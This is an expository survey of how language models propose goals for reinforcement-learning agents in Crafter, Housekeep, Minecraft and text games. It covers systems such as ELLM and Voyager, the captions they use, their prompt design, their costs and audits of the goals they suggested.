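# Goals suggested by language models for embodied and game agents

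## Goals for agents that have no set task

A suggested goal is a short text, such as "chop tree", that a language model proposes for an agent to achieve in a game or simulator. Researchers use such goals when the agent has no list of tasks or scoring rule. The language model proposes a goal, a test checks whether the agent achieved it, and the agent keeps what it learned. Two systems from 2023 established this approach. ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models) rewards a learning agent for reaching suggested goals. Voyager uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to set tasks in the video game Minecraft and stores the programs that complete them. Both systems address the problem that an agent that learns from reward cannot learn without it, which is much older than language models.

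### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation of its environment and chooses an action, and a reward function returns a number that measures how good that action was. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. An episode is one run, from a starting state until something ends it, such as the death of the game character or a time limit. Training changes the policy so that the expected sum of rewards over an episode goes up. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the sum from step t onwards as

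rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the shorter route wins. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as a further input, so that one network can chop a tree when the goal is "chop tree" and look for a lake when it is "drink water". Its simplest reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

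Someone has to write an agent's reward function. Many arcade games keep a running score that works well as a reward, but infrequent rewards work poorly. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a maze of nine rooms, started the agent in the room farthest from the goal and rewarded it only for reaching the goal. An agent that learned from this reward alone never reached the goal in any of their trials, so it never received a reward to learn from. Open-ended games are harder still because they may have no such goal, and writing a reward by hand for everything an agent might usefully do in them takes a great deal of engineering.

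### Novelty and its limits

One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the learning system computes for itself rather than taking from the environment's task. A popular kind rewards novelty. In the version that Burda and colleagues studied, called curiosity, a second network learns to predict what the agent will observe after its next action, and the reward is the squared error of that prediction. Familiar places become predictable and yield little reward, so the agent moves on. Burda and colleagues ran such agents in 54 environments with no task reward, and the agents often scored game points anyway. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, a wall full of holes is harder to predict than a fresh one, so an agent rewarded for prediction error ends up breaking bricks and staying alive. They attribute this to game designers, who lay out games so that new things and worthwhile things tend to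 come together. If so, curiosity might work much less well in a world that nobody designed for a player.

The standard example of how rewarding prediction error can go wrong is an agent that can press a button to switch a TV to a random channel. No amount of experience makes the next picture predictable, so the prediction error never falls and the agent keeps being rewarded for pressing the button. More generally, when an outcome is random, even a perfect model leaves an expected reward equal to the outcome's entropy (a measure of how unpredictable it is), so the agent will seek out the most random thing it can find. Burda and colleagues tested this by adding a TV to their maze, along with an action that changes the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

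The first fix for the noisy-TV problem rewards an agent only for prediction errors that shrink over time. It goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, according to Mavor-Parker and colleagues in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). Hou, An and Du (2025) develop the idea in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. Their system estimates how large the prediction error would have been before the model's latest update, then subtracts the current error to get the reward. The agent earns roughly nothing for watching static on a screen, because the model never gets better at predicting it. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem. Researchers who work with goals apply the same idea to tasks, where learning progress means the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task.

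The noisy TV may be the easy case. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ELLM, describes a harder one, in which an agent in a house works through every distinct arrangement of the furniture. Each arrangement is new rather than noise, and the agent can learn to produce it reliably, yet hardly anybody would want the result. Rewarding learning progress does not solve this, because the agent would be rewarded for any regularity its model can still learn and would still lack information about which outcomes are worth having.

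People bring such information to an unfamiliar game. They expect keys to open doors and ladders to be climbable, and they suspect that a snake is an enemy. Du and colleagues cite an experiment in which players explored far less well after researchers removed these familiar meanings from the game.

### Agents that set their own goals

In another line of work, agents pursue goals instead of surprises. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", when it generates its own goals and learns to master them. Their survey distinguishes two kinds of motivation. Knowledge-based motivation, which includes curiosity, rewards an agent according to how its experience compares with what it already knows. Competence-based motivation rewards it for achieving its goals.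 They define a goal as a compact representation of the goal paired with a function that measures progress towards it, and a skill as a goal together with a policy that reaches it.

An autotelic agent needs a source of goals and a way to score each of them. According to Du and colleagues, people defined both by hand for each environment in most earlier systems, which automated only the choice among the available goals. With ELLM, they propose that language models take over this work. The resulting intrinsic reward helps to the extent that it is easier to optimise than the eventual task's reward and well aligned with it, so that an agent that has learned to earn the intrinsic reward will also do well on the task. Since the agent explores before anyone has given it a task, that alignment is not guaranteed.

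Du and colleagues set three requirements for goals that are likely to prepare an agent for a later task. The goals should be diverse, because a wider range makes it more likely that one of them resembles the behaviour the task requires. They should follow common sense, like "chop a tree" rather than "drink a tree". They should also be feasible in the agent's present situation, so "chop a tree" is a good goal only when a tree is in view.

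Du and colleagues' common-sense requirement rules out goals that are impossible, such as drinking a tree, and goals that are possible but unlikely to be among those humans care about, such as walking into lava. Satisfying it therefore takes some knowledge of what people want as well as knowledge of how the world works.

A language model is a plausible source of goals because its training text records much of what people do, including the conventions they follow without stating them. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) also argue that people take most of their goals from other people, such as finishing college or playing the piano, so nothing leads an agent that learns in isolation toward goals that people care about. Their system, LMA3, replaces that social contact with a language model, which they call a crude model of human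 interests.

A language-model prior is what a language model treats as likely or sensible before it has any evidence from the agent's environment. The prior may well cover diversity and common sense, but it contains no information about the agent's current surroundings, such as whether a tree is in view. A system therefore also needs grounding, a connection between the suggested goal and what the agent's situation contains and allows.

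### Four environments

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Each episode takes place on a new map, where the player must eat, drink, sleep and fend off monsters. The episode ends when the player's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. The player progresses through a tree of 22 achievements. For instance, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe.

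Du and colleagues modified the game for ELLM. The original has 17 actions, including a general "do" command whose effect depends on what the player is facing. They replaced this scheme with 260 actions, mostly verb-noun combinations, so that the agent would have to avoid many nonsensical ones, such as "drink furnace". They also made training easier for every method they compared by strengthening the player's attacks and cutting the wood needed for a table from two pieces to one.

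*Housekeep* (2022), by Kant and colleagues, is a benchmark in which a simulated robot tidies a house without instructions about what belongs where. The correct placements come from a dataset of human preferences about where objects go in tidy and untidy homes. Du and colleagues cut the benchmark down to four single-room scenes with five misplaced objects each. The robot uses low-level actions such as moving forward, turning, looking up or down, and picking up or placing an object.

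Minecraft is a three-dimensional world of blocks with no prescribed end goal, in which players gather materials and progress from wooden tools to stone, iron and diamond ones. Voyager plays through Mineflayer, a JavaScript interface, instead of looking at the screen and pressing keys. Each action is a piece of code, such as a function that mines a certain block or crafts a certain item, and may take many moves in the game.

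LMA3 learns in CookingWorld, a text-based kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. The agent reads descriptions and issues commands. An episode lasts 25 steps, and at each step the agent can use about 30 to 50 of the 143 possible commands. The kitchen is the same at the start of every episode and comes with no goals or rewards, so LMA3 has to come up with its own goals, such as "slice a yellow potato".

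### The two founding loops

ELLM runs the following loop at every step of the game during exploration pretraining, the phase of reinforcement learning before the agent has a target task. A state captioner describes the agent's current observation in text, which in Crafter covers what is in view, what the agent carries and conditions such as hunger. A language model uses this text to suggest goals, and a filter removes any that the agent has already achieved in the current episode. The policy then chooses an action. A transition captioner describes what the action did, and the system compares that description with the suggested goals. If the closest match is similar enough, the agent receives a reward that grows with the similarity. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the reward to update the policy network. The language model has already been pretrained on text, and its weights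 don't change during this phase.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to propose one task at a time, based on a text description of the agent's state and lists of the tasks the agent has completed and failed. GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript program for the task, given up to five saved programs that look relevant. After the program runs in the game, a second instance of GPT-4 assesses from the agent's state whether the task is complete. If it is, the system saves the program in a skill library for use in later tasks. If not, GPT-4 revises the program using the game's messages, any error reports and the second instance's criticism. After four unsuccessful rounds, the system records a failure and prompts GPT-4 for another task. The system doesn't change any network weights. It stores what the agent has learned in the skill library and the two task lists, which people can read.

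The loops share five parts. Description puts the agent's situation into words, and proposal produces the goal. The completion check decides whether the agent reached the goal, using a similarity score in ELLM and a model's judgement in Voyager. Learning turns a successful attempt into something the agent can use again, by adjusting weights in ELLM and saving a program in Voyager. Ordering determines when each goal comes up. Voyager uses an automatic curriculum, a procedure that generates the next task from the agent's progress so far without a human choosing it, whereas in ELLM the order depends on the scene in front of the agent and on the filter. An error in one part can affect another. If the description omits a tree, a proposal to chop it becomes less likely, and if the completion check passes a failed attempt, the agent learns from that attempt as if it had succeeded.

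Even if every part of the loop worked, it would still be unclear whose priorities the skills follow. Du and colleagues describe ELLM's goals as "plausibly useful", which is what a language model's prior can provide. Plausible usefulness is different from human priorities, meaning what people choose to pursue or value in an environment when asked or observed. Environments vary in how well they can show the difference. Housekeep has a record of people's preferences, while Crafter's achievements are one designer's list. In Minecraft, Wang and colleagues' prompt sets the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible, which does not account for players who would rather build a house. An agent could learn many sensibly named skills this way before anyone had found out whether people would have chosen them.

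## Describing the agent's situation to the language model

In both ELLM and Voyager, the language model receives only text, so it can take the agent's situation into account only as far as the prompt describes it. The choice of what to include therefore limits the goals the model can suggest. For example, if the prompt leaves out how much wood the agent carries, it is hard for the model to determine what the agent can build. However, each added detail makes two situations less likely to produce the same prompt, and a system can reuse an earlier answer only when the prompt repeats.

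### From grid to caption in Crafter

ELLM's state captioner for Crafter is a program that fills in a template using the simulator's data instead of the screen image. The simulator has a label, such as "tree" or "water", for each grid cell in view, and the captioner includes each label once, however many cells carry it. It treats the inventory the same way. It then adds a word for each of the player's health statuses that is below its maximum, so a hunger value under 9 becomes "hungry". The sample scenes in Du and colleagues' prompt also name the object the player is targeting.

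Suppose the player is in the middle of this patch of the map, facing right, with five pieces of wood and a hunger value of 4:

```
grass   tree    tree     grass   water
grass   cow     player   tree    water
grass   grass   grass    grass   grass
```

The caption would read roughly: "You see grass, tree, cow, and water. You are targeting tree. You have in your inventory wood. You are hungry." It reduces fourteen labelled cells to four words. It would be the same if the player had one piece of wood, if the cow stood at the far edge of the view, or if hunger had dropped to 1 and the player was about to starve.

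How much this matters depends on the rules of the game. Under Crafter's original rules, a table takes two pieces of wood, so a caption that mentions wood would not show whether the player had enough to build one. Du and colleagues' version requires only one piece, so the problem doesn't arise. The loss of layout did affect one of their test tasks, which asks the agent to plant two plants in a row. They point out that even a highly skilled ELLM agent cannot have learned this during exploration pretraining, because the captioner has no concept of a row.

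Some poor suggestions have other causes. About one in seven did not fit the agent's situation, and Du and colleagues' examples include making a crafting table without wood and mining stone without a pickaxe. The caption lists the inventory, so the prompt showed that the wood was missing, and the language model failed to use that information. The pickaxe case also depends on the rule that stone requires a pickaxe, and the captions describe scenes but state no rules. The prompt lists the verbs the agent can use but not the things it can make, and the language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe.

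The captioner also uses the simulator's labels, which are always correct, and a robot would have no such labels. Du and colleagues suggest using object detectors or captioning models in the real world. They tested a learned captioner only as a replacement for the transition captioner, so their results don't show how well ELLM would work if a state caption described a bush as a cow.

### Pairs of objects and places in Housekeep

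In Housekeep, the captioner uses a segmentation sensor that labels every object in the robot's camera view. It lists the visible objects, the object the robot is holding, and the receptacles (furniture and containers that can hold things). The system also remembers receptacles from earlier in the episode, so a goal can involve a shelf that is no longer in view.

ELLM then pairs every visible object with every known receptacle and asks the language model a yes-or-no question about each pair. One example in the prompt is whether to store a mixing bowl in the dishwasher. Because the question mentions only the object and the receptacle, the answer can't depend on whether the dishwasher is full or where the bowl is now. That may be a reasonable simplification for tidying, since where an object belongs depends mostly on what it is.

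### Voyager's state fields

Voyager gives GPT-4 a much longer description. Wang and colleagues include the agent's equipment and its inventory with counts, for example four pieces of raw iron, one of coal and seven oak planks. The prompt also lists the kinds of block within 32 blocks of the agent, other blocks it has recently seen, and nearby creatures from nearest to farthest. It gives the biome (the type of landscape, such as forest or beach), the time of day, the agent's coordinates, and its health and hunger out of 20. It shows chests with their contents, or as "Unknown" if the agent has not opened them. It also lists completed and failed tasks, a history that ELLM's captions lack.

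With the counts, GPT-4 can set quantities, and Wang and colleagues prompt it for tasks in forms such as "Mine [quantity] [block]". The description of the surroundings, however, is still a set of names. It shows that there is water within 32 blocks but not in which direction, and it doesn't show whether four torches stand in a row. Wang and colleagues therefore instruct GPT-4 to avoid tasks that can only be verified by looking at the screen, such as placing four torches or digging a hole of a given shape. The instruction rules out all placing, building, planting and trading tasks, which include much of what people do in Minecraft.

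GPT-4 does not receive every field from the start. Under a warm-up schedule, the prompt grows as the agent completes tasks:

| Tasks completed | Information added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | Core inventory (logs, planks, sticks, crafting table, furnace, dirt, coal, pickaxe, sword and axe), equipment, nearby blocks, position |
| 5 | Nearby creatures |
| 7 | Full inventory |
| 10 | Other recently seen blocks, biome |
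| 15 | Health, hunger, time of day, questions and answers about the game |

Wang and colleagues want the agent to learn basic skills before more intricate ones, so their prompt leaves out some information at first. It doesn't mention a nearby zombie until the agent has completed five tasks, or show that the agent is starving until it has completed fifteen. This should lead to more gathering and crafting tasks early on, but some tasks may ignore an urgent need. The schedule's effect is unknown because Wang and colleagues tested six other design choices by removing or replacing them, but not this one.

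The questions and answers supply knowledge of the game's rules. GPT-3.5, a cheaper OpenAI model, uses the agent's state and progress to generate five to ten questions, each paired with a concept. For example, "How to make a wooden pickaxe?" is paired with "wooden pickaxe". The system uses the concept to find the most relevant page of a Minecraft wiki, and GPT-3.5 answers from that page and its own knowledge, or outputs "Unknown". Each question has to make sense to a reader who doesn't know the agent's situation, so GPT-3.5 can generate a question about which creatures live in a sparse jungle but not about whether there is water nearby, which no wiki could answer.

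Wang and colleagues treat the wiki as optional because GPT-3.5's knowledge of Minecraft is already good. They expect the wiki to help more in a game that the model's training data covers poorly. Even with the added knowledge, GPT-4 occasionally gave the agent the task of crafting a "copper sword", which did not exist in the game.

### Past episodes and running games

LMA3 needs no captioner, because CookingWorld already responds to each command in text. Colas and colleagues give the language model an action-by-action record of the agent's whole previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached. The model has to propose a new goal and break it into two to four goals from the list. The record shows what the kitchen contains and how it responds to commands, and the list shows what the agent can do.

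A record of the last episode can describe the current one in CookingWorld only because the kitchen is the same at the start of every episode, which Colas and colleagues assume partly for this reason. In Crafter, each episode has a new map, so the record would contain trees that are no longer there. Even in CookingWorld, the record may omit the contents of a cupboard that the agent never opened.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that plays commercial 3D games from video frames, using a keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's underlying state. A Gemini model runs alongside the agent in the same game and sets its tasks, which it can change as the agent plays. The model is prompted to give instructions that the agent can probably carry out from the current state. Such a system could work in games for which nobody has written a captioner. But it lacks Crafter's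 grid of correct labels, so how well a task fits the situation depends on how well the model recognises what is happening in the game.

### What a detailed description costs

ELLM queries the language model for new suggestions at every step of the game. Du and colleagues estimate that a run of 5 million steps, at 0.02 seconds per query, would need 27 hours for queries alone and cost thousands of dollars. OpenAI's rate limit would have made it far slower. They avoided most of this by caching the model's response to each prompt and reusing it when the prompt recurred. They kept the cache from one run to the next, and by the end of their experiments a run needed almost no new queries.

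Coarse captions make it possible to reuse cached responses. A caption that records only whether the player has any wood, stone and coal has 2³ = 8 versions. If it gave a count from 0 to 9 for each material, it would have 10³ = 1,000, and adding distances to the objects in view would multiply that number. Leaving out the agent's history also helps, because a caption that listed past achievements would recur much less often. ELLM avoids repeated goals by applying its once-per-episode filter after the suggestions come back, so the prompt stays the same and the cached response remains usable. Du and colleagues propose adding past achievements to the prompt to improve the suggestions, but cached responses could then be reused less often.

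In Housekeep, each question is about one object and one receptacle, so ten objects and ten receptacles produce at most 100 questions, however long the robot practises. A single question about the whole room would change every time the robot moved something, so it would have to be asked again.

Voyager and LMA3 can use longer prompts because they request goals less often. Voyager's prompt includes coordinates and a growing list of tasks, so the same prompt will rarely occur twice. However, the system needs a new task only when the agent finishes or abandons the last one. LMA3 requests one goal per episode, although it also uses the language model to describe and judge what the agent did. Colas and colleagues made 550,000 calls of about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each, which cost about $4,400 at 2023 prices. A single run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240. They estimated that training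 a large neural policy to generalise well in a complex environment might take a million episodes and cost about $22,400 per run.

### Images and video

Multimodal models accept pictures as well as text, so they could supply what a caption leaves out. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) tested this with Voyager. It first replaced GPT-4 with the multimodal GPT-4o, then added a screenshot from the agent's viewpoint to the prompts for choosing tasks, writing code and checking success. The original Voyager took 21 iterations on average to make an iron pickaxe. The GPT-4o version took 25 without screenshots and 27 with them, and both GPT-4o versions succeeded in only two of three runs within the limit of 30 iterations. With so few runs, this is no evidence that pictures help with gathering resources. Voyager's text already names the nearby blocks and counts the inventory, which may be all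 that such tasks require.

Text descriptions are inadequate for building. A further version of the agent, with vision, completed an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 iterations, whereas the original built none. But Smyth and Suglia had also removed the prompt lines that discouraged building and changed the overall aim to building as many diverse things as possible, so the improvement may not be due to vision alone. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that vision matters. Their text-only Voyager could build a house and a portal when people looked at the structures and criticised them, or broke the job into smaller steps.

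Smyth and Suglia did not measure whether the screenshots made the proposed tasks more feasible. The agent succeeded at 39% of the building tasks it attempted, but it may have failed either because a task was impossible or because it built poorly. When Smyth and Suglia chose the structures themselves, all of them possible in the game, the agent succeeded in only 18 of 50 attempts (36%). Poor building could account for many of the failures on the proposed tasks.

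*Imagine, Verify, Execute* (Lee, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025) combines an image with a description that preserves layout. Its system, IVE, explores by moving objects on a tabletop, in simulation and with a real robot. GPT-4o converts the camera image into a scene graph, a list of objects and the relations between them, such as a blue block stacked on a tray. GPT-4o then receives the image, the graph and similar graphs from earlier in the exploration, and proposes a new graph with the same objects in different relations, so it can't propose a goal about an object that the graph doesn't contain.

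Before the robot moves, a separate GPT-4o step called the verifier predicts the plan's result from recent actions and their outcomes. It can reject a plan and explain why, for example because the tray is too full to hold a cup. IVE visited a wider range of arrangements than reinforcement-learning baselines, with 4.1 to 7.8 times the entropy. That comparison covers the whole system, including its memory and verifier, so it does not isolate the contribution of the image.

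*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) comes closer to measuring feasibility. A vision-language model receives the first frame of a game situation and the full list of actions, and proposes as many tasks as it can. The agent attempts each task up to five times, with 50 steps per attempt, and the system keeps only the tasks the model judges successful. The number of tasks kept gives an estimate of how many proposals were feasible. This estimate is probably low, because a feasible task may be too hard for the agent, though it would be higher if the model wrongly judged failed attempts successful.

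Video can also show how well the agent plays, which a list of nearby objects cannot. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), the model that picks the next task receives a video of a team of agents fighting opponents, along with the team's win rate. It uses these to choose a map and difficulty level that should be interesting without being too advanced for the agents.

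Pictures may work best alongside text. *Gym-V* (2026) compared agents that learned from images alone with agents that also received captions, and the captions improved learning in all four environments. In a longest-path task, the agent made little progress without a caption but came close to the best possible score with one. Du and colleagues found that Crafter agents also did better with captions and pixels than with pixels alone. However, both results concern the agent that acts. A model that proposes goals may interpret images more easily than a small network that is still learning to do so.

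## Prompting for goals and what the models propose

A prompt needs a question for the language model as well as a description of the agent's situation. In ELLM, Du and colleagues tried two kinds of question. They either asked the model to list goals in its own words (open-ended) or gave it one candidate goal and asked whether the agent should pursue it (closed).

### Open and closed questions

ELLM asks Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write code, open-ended questions in Crafter. The prompt starts with eight valid verbs: sleep, eat, attack, chop, drink, place, make and mine. It then gives two sample scenes, each with a list of suitable goals, and ends with the current caption and the question "What do you do?" Codex responds with a list of goals. The sample scenes keep the wording consistent, but the list can include things that don't exist in the game.

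In Housekeep, ELLM asks closed questions of text-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The prompt contains three solved examples, including a "No" for storing a dirty spoon on a chair and a "Yes" for a clean sock in a drawer. For each new pair of object and receptacle, the system compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible answers, and accepts the goal g when

log p(Yes | g) > log p(No | g).

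This is the same as requiring "Yes" to be more probable than "No". A pair passes regardless of the model's confidence, whether the probabilities are 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.25 for "No" or 0.90 and 0.05. The accepted pairs then produce two kinds of goal: picking up an object that is not yet in an accepted receptacle, and placing a held object in one.

Du and colleagues recommend open-ended questions for open-ended exploration and closed questions for environments where the set of possible goals is large but clearly limited. In Housekeep, every useful goal has the form "put this object there", so a program can list all the candidates. Listing them in Crafter would require knowing the names of everything the player can make or use, which is part of the knowledge the language model is supposed to supply. It would also require asking a separate question for each combination of verb and noun in each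 distinct scene.

With closed questions, the model judges every candidate goal, so it can reject a good one but can't overlook any on the list. With open-ended questions, it can leave out something essential, though it can also propose goals the designers never thought of. Du and colleagues also mention closed questions over a restricted set of goals as one way to keep a model's social biases out of an agent's real-world behaviour. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) applies a related form to task ordering by having a model judge, before training, which of 256 fixed goals are likely to yield progress.

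### An audit of the Crafter goals

Du and colleagues sorted Codex's suggestions into four categories, and did the same for the goals that earned the agent a reward:

| Category | Examples | Share of suggested goals | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | chop tree, attack skeleton, place plant | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Infeasible in context | make crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
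| Against common sense | mine grass, attack plant | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game | make path, place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

The "impossible" goals are often sensible. For example, building a house is a reasonable goal in a survival game, but Crafter has no houses.

Trial and error removes almost all infeasible goals. An agent cannot place lava in a game that doesn't allow it or drink water where there is none, so these suggestions never produce a reward. The remaining 1.1% comes from the completion check, which tests only whether the agent took the named action in front of the right object. An agent that tries to mine stone without a pickaxe can therefore earn the reward without getting any stone.

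The agent can also easily earn rewards for suggested goals that go against common sense. To "attack plant", it only has to face a plant and choose that action. It gains nothing in the game, but it is rewarded because the description of its action matches the suggestion.

The loss of the infeasible goals explains only part of the rise in the share of pointless goals, from 16.4% of suggestions to 32.4% of rewards. If the agent had achieved good and pointless suggestions at the same rate, pointless ones would make up 16.4 / (64.9 + 16.4), or about 20%, of the rewards. In fact, a pointless suggestion was nearly twice as likely as a good one to result in a reward. One reason may be that pointless goals have few prerequisites.

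The once-per-episode filter may also contribute. Codex suggested 51 different goals, of which only 15 were good, so it must have repeated the good ones often for them to make up 64.9% of its suggestions. But the agent can earn a reward for each goal only once per episode, so chopping a tree and attacking a plant each count as one rewarded goal, however often Codex suggests them. Of the 21 different goals that earned rewards, 10 were good.

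### How much the prompt supplied

The two sample scenes contain seven different goals: eat plant, chop tree, attack skeleton, drink water, chop grass, attack cow and place plant. Codex suggested all seven, and they made up 7 of its 15 good goals (47%). Six of them were among the 10 good goals that earned rewards. Of the other 44 goals that Codex suggested, only 8 were good.

The audit is weaker evidence of Codex's knowledge because Du and colleagues had already given the model much of the list of goals as examples, although it still had to choose goals that fitted each scene. The examples also correspond closely to Crafter achievements or steps towards them, and Du and colleagues measure exploration by counting achievements.

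Du and colleagues tested a second prompt with one sample scene and only two example goals, "eat plant" and "attack skeleton". They replaced the other examples with nine instructions, telling the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft, avoid undesirable actions such as eating a skeleton, and prioritize things the agent had not yet achieved. The share of good suggestions fell to 34.1%. Another 21.0% were infeasible in context, 20.5% went against common sense and 24.5% were impossible in the game. The instruction to use knowledge of Minecraft may have contributed to the rise in impossible goals, since Minecraft allows many things that Crafter does not. But they changed the examples and the instructions together, so the cause is uncertain.

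The agent nevertheless explored about as well as before. Du and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the suggestions doesn't correlate perfectly with success. This makes sense if an unachievable suggestion does the agent little harm. It brings no reward, so it doesn't reinforce any behaviour, and the agent can still learn from the good goals as long as they come up often enough.

With the second prompt, pointless goals made up 54.8% of rewarded goals and good ones 44.4%, so the agent earned more than half of its rewards for things like attacking plants. The measure of exploration doesn't capture this because it counts only the achievements an agent unlocks. An agent could therefore pick up more and more useless habits without lowering its score.

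### Results with a newer model

Du and colleagues found that larger GPT-3 models made considerably better suggestions and led to better performance. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran ELLM with DeepSeek-V3, a much newer model, in Craftax-Classic, a faster reimplementation of Crafter. To save time and money, they queried the model every 200 steps instead of at every step.

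Their score combines the success rates ρ₁, …, ρ_N, in percent, on the game's N = 22 achievements:

score = exp( (1/N) Σ ln(1 + ρᵢ) ) − 1

The logarithm gives more weight to progress on achievements that the agent rarely unlocks, so a rise from 0% to 10% on one achievement adds more than a rise from 80% to 90% on another. After 5 million steps, ELLM scored 28.4%, compared with 24.8% for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses no language model. Both reached the sixth of the game's eight levels of achievement. ELLM's advantage is modest, and it is uncertain because PPO's score varied by 5.7 points between runs.

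These scores measure how the agent played, which depends on many things besides the goals. Finding out whether DeepSeek-V3 proposed fewer pointless goals than Codex would take another audit of the suggestions.

### Goals the model never proposes

With the original prompt, Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs before mining stone. Half of Crafter's 22 achievements require making this pickaxe.

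An omission like this can do more damage than a bad suggestion. The agent wastes some time on a bad suggestion, but it gets no reward for a goal that the model never suggests. If it made a pickaxe by accident, nothing would encourage it to do so again. Du and colleagues warn that such gaps can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill. The audit can't reveal these gaps because it only examines the goals that the model proposed.

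Du and colleagues list four possible remedies. The first is to add a reward for novelty, so that the agent has a reason to try things the language model didn't mention. The designer could also tell the model about past achievements and other feedback from the environment, put knowledge of the game into the prompt, or train the model further on data from the task. The last two require someone to already have that knowledge or data, which reduces the benefit of using a general model.

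Qi and colleagues' system, SGRL, uses a language model to write a program that generates goals, instead of having the model list them. They describe the game and instruct DeepSeek-R1 to write code that tracks survival needs, resources, achievements and the order of tool dependencies. The program reads a caption and returns three goals with priorities, so the system doesn't need to query the model again for each scene. A person can also read the program before training and check whether it includes the wooden pickaxe.

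SGRL scored 33.8% after 5 million steps and collected diamonds, which ELLM never did. But SGRL also restricts the agent to actions that fit the current goals, so its advantage over ELLM doesn't come from the goals alone.

### Voyager's instructions to GPT-4

Wang and colleagues' prompt for Voyager contains a good deal of guidance about what is worth doing. It is written in the first person, as if by the player, whose stated ultimate goal is to discover many different things, complete a wide variety of tasks, and become the best Minecraft player in the world. GPT-4 must act as a mentor, writing out its reasoning about the player's progress before naming the next task.

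The task must be a single short phrase in a format such as "Craft [quantity] [item]", "Smelt [quantity] [item]", "Kill [quantity] [mob]" (a mob is a creature in the game) or "Equip [item]". These formats make tasks specific and favour gathering, crafting and fighting over tasks that are hard to express as items and quantities. Wang and colleagues also rule out tasks that the system could not verify from the player's status.

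In Voyager, Wang and colleagues prompt GPT-4 to propose tasks that are novel and interesting but not too hard. They explain that the player should look for rare resources and upgrade tools with better materials, but may lack the resources or skills for some tasks. GPT-4 must balance these demands using the lists of completed and failed tasks, and may repeat a task only when the player needs more materials for something harder. ELLM's filter enforces a similar preference for new goals automatically, whereas Voyager relies on GPT-4 to follow the instruction.

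The prompt also forbids GPT-4 to propose building or digging a shelter, even at night, because the player wants to explore rather than stay in one place. People often make shelter a priority on their first night in Minecraft because monsters come out in the dark, so GPT-4 might well have proposed it without this rule. Voyager's tasks therefore reflect both Wang and colleagues' idea of a good explorer and GPT-4's knowledge of the game, and readers can't separate the two influences by looking at the list of tasks alone.

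Wang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 proposed nonexistent items, so its rate can't be compared with ELLM's 5.0%. Their two examples are a copper sword and a copper chestplate. Both sound plausible because Minecraft had copper, and it had swords and chestplates made from other metals.

GPT-4 made similar errors when writing programs. It tended to use cobblestone as fuel, which the game doesn't accept, and sometimes called functions that didn't exist. In one case its program tried to craft an "acacia axe". Acacia is a kind of wood in the game, but an axe made from it is just called a wooden axe. GPT-4 received an error message that no item had that name and rewrote the program to craft a wooden axe.

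The error message reached the part of the system that writes programs, but the part that proposes tasks receives much less information. If the agent fails to craft a copper sword, the task goes onto a list headed "Failed tasks that are too hard", with no indication that the item doesn't exist. GPT-4 could reasonably propose gathering more copper and trying again later.

### Correcting recipes from experience

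Several systems use an agent's experience to correct a language model's errors about the facts of a game, such as which ingredients an item requires. These corrections can show that a goal was infeasible or that its prerequisites were wrong, but they don't affect a goal like "attack plant", which the agent achieves whenever it tries.

An early example is DECKARD, a Minecraft agent that Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* Before training, they asked Codex for the requirements of 391 items. Codex named the right ingredients for 66% of the items, and both the right ingredients and the right quantities for 55%. For the 37 items in the sequence of tools, the figures were 81% and 69%.

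DECKARD turns these predictions into a graph that links each item to the things it requires, then alternates between two phases. In the Dream phase, it looks for items that are predicted to be one step beyond what the agent can already obtain. After the agent has learned to make planks, for example, a door and a stick both qualify. If the final target is a wooden pickaxe, DECKARD drops the door, because the predicted recipe for the pickaxe doesn't use one. In the Wake phase, the agent carries out the steps it knows and explores until it obtains the new item or runs out of time. If the agent succeeds, DECKARD replaces the predicted links with the observed ones.

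If the agent keeps failing to reach the predicted items, DECKARD stops prioritizing them and explores from everything the agent has already obtained, which gives it a chance to recover from a wrong prediction. For instance, Codex predicted that the player could collect glass without tools or crafting, but the agent eventually crafted glass and recorded the correct recipe.

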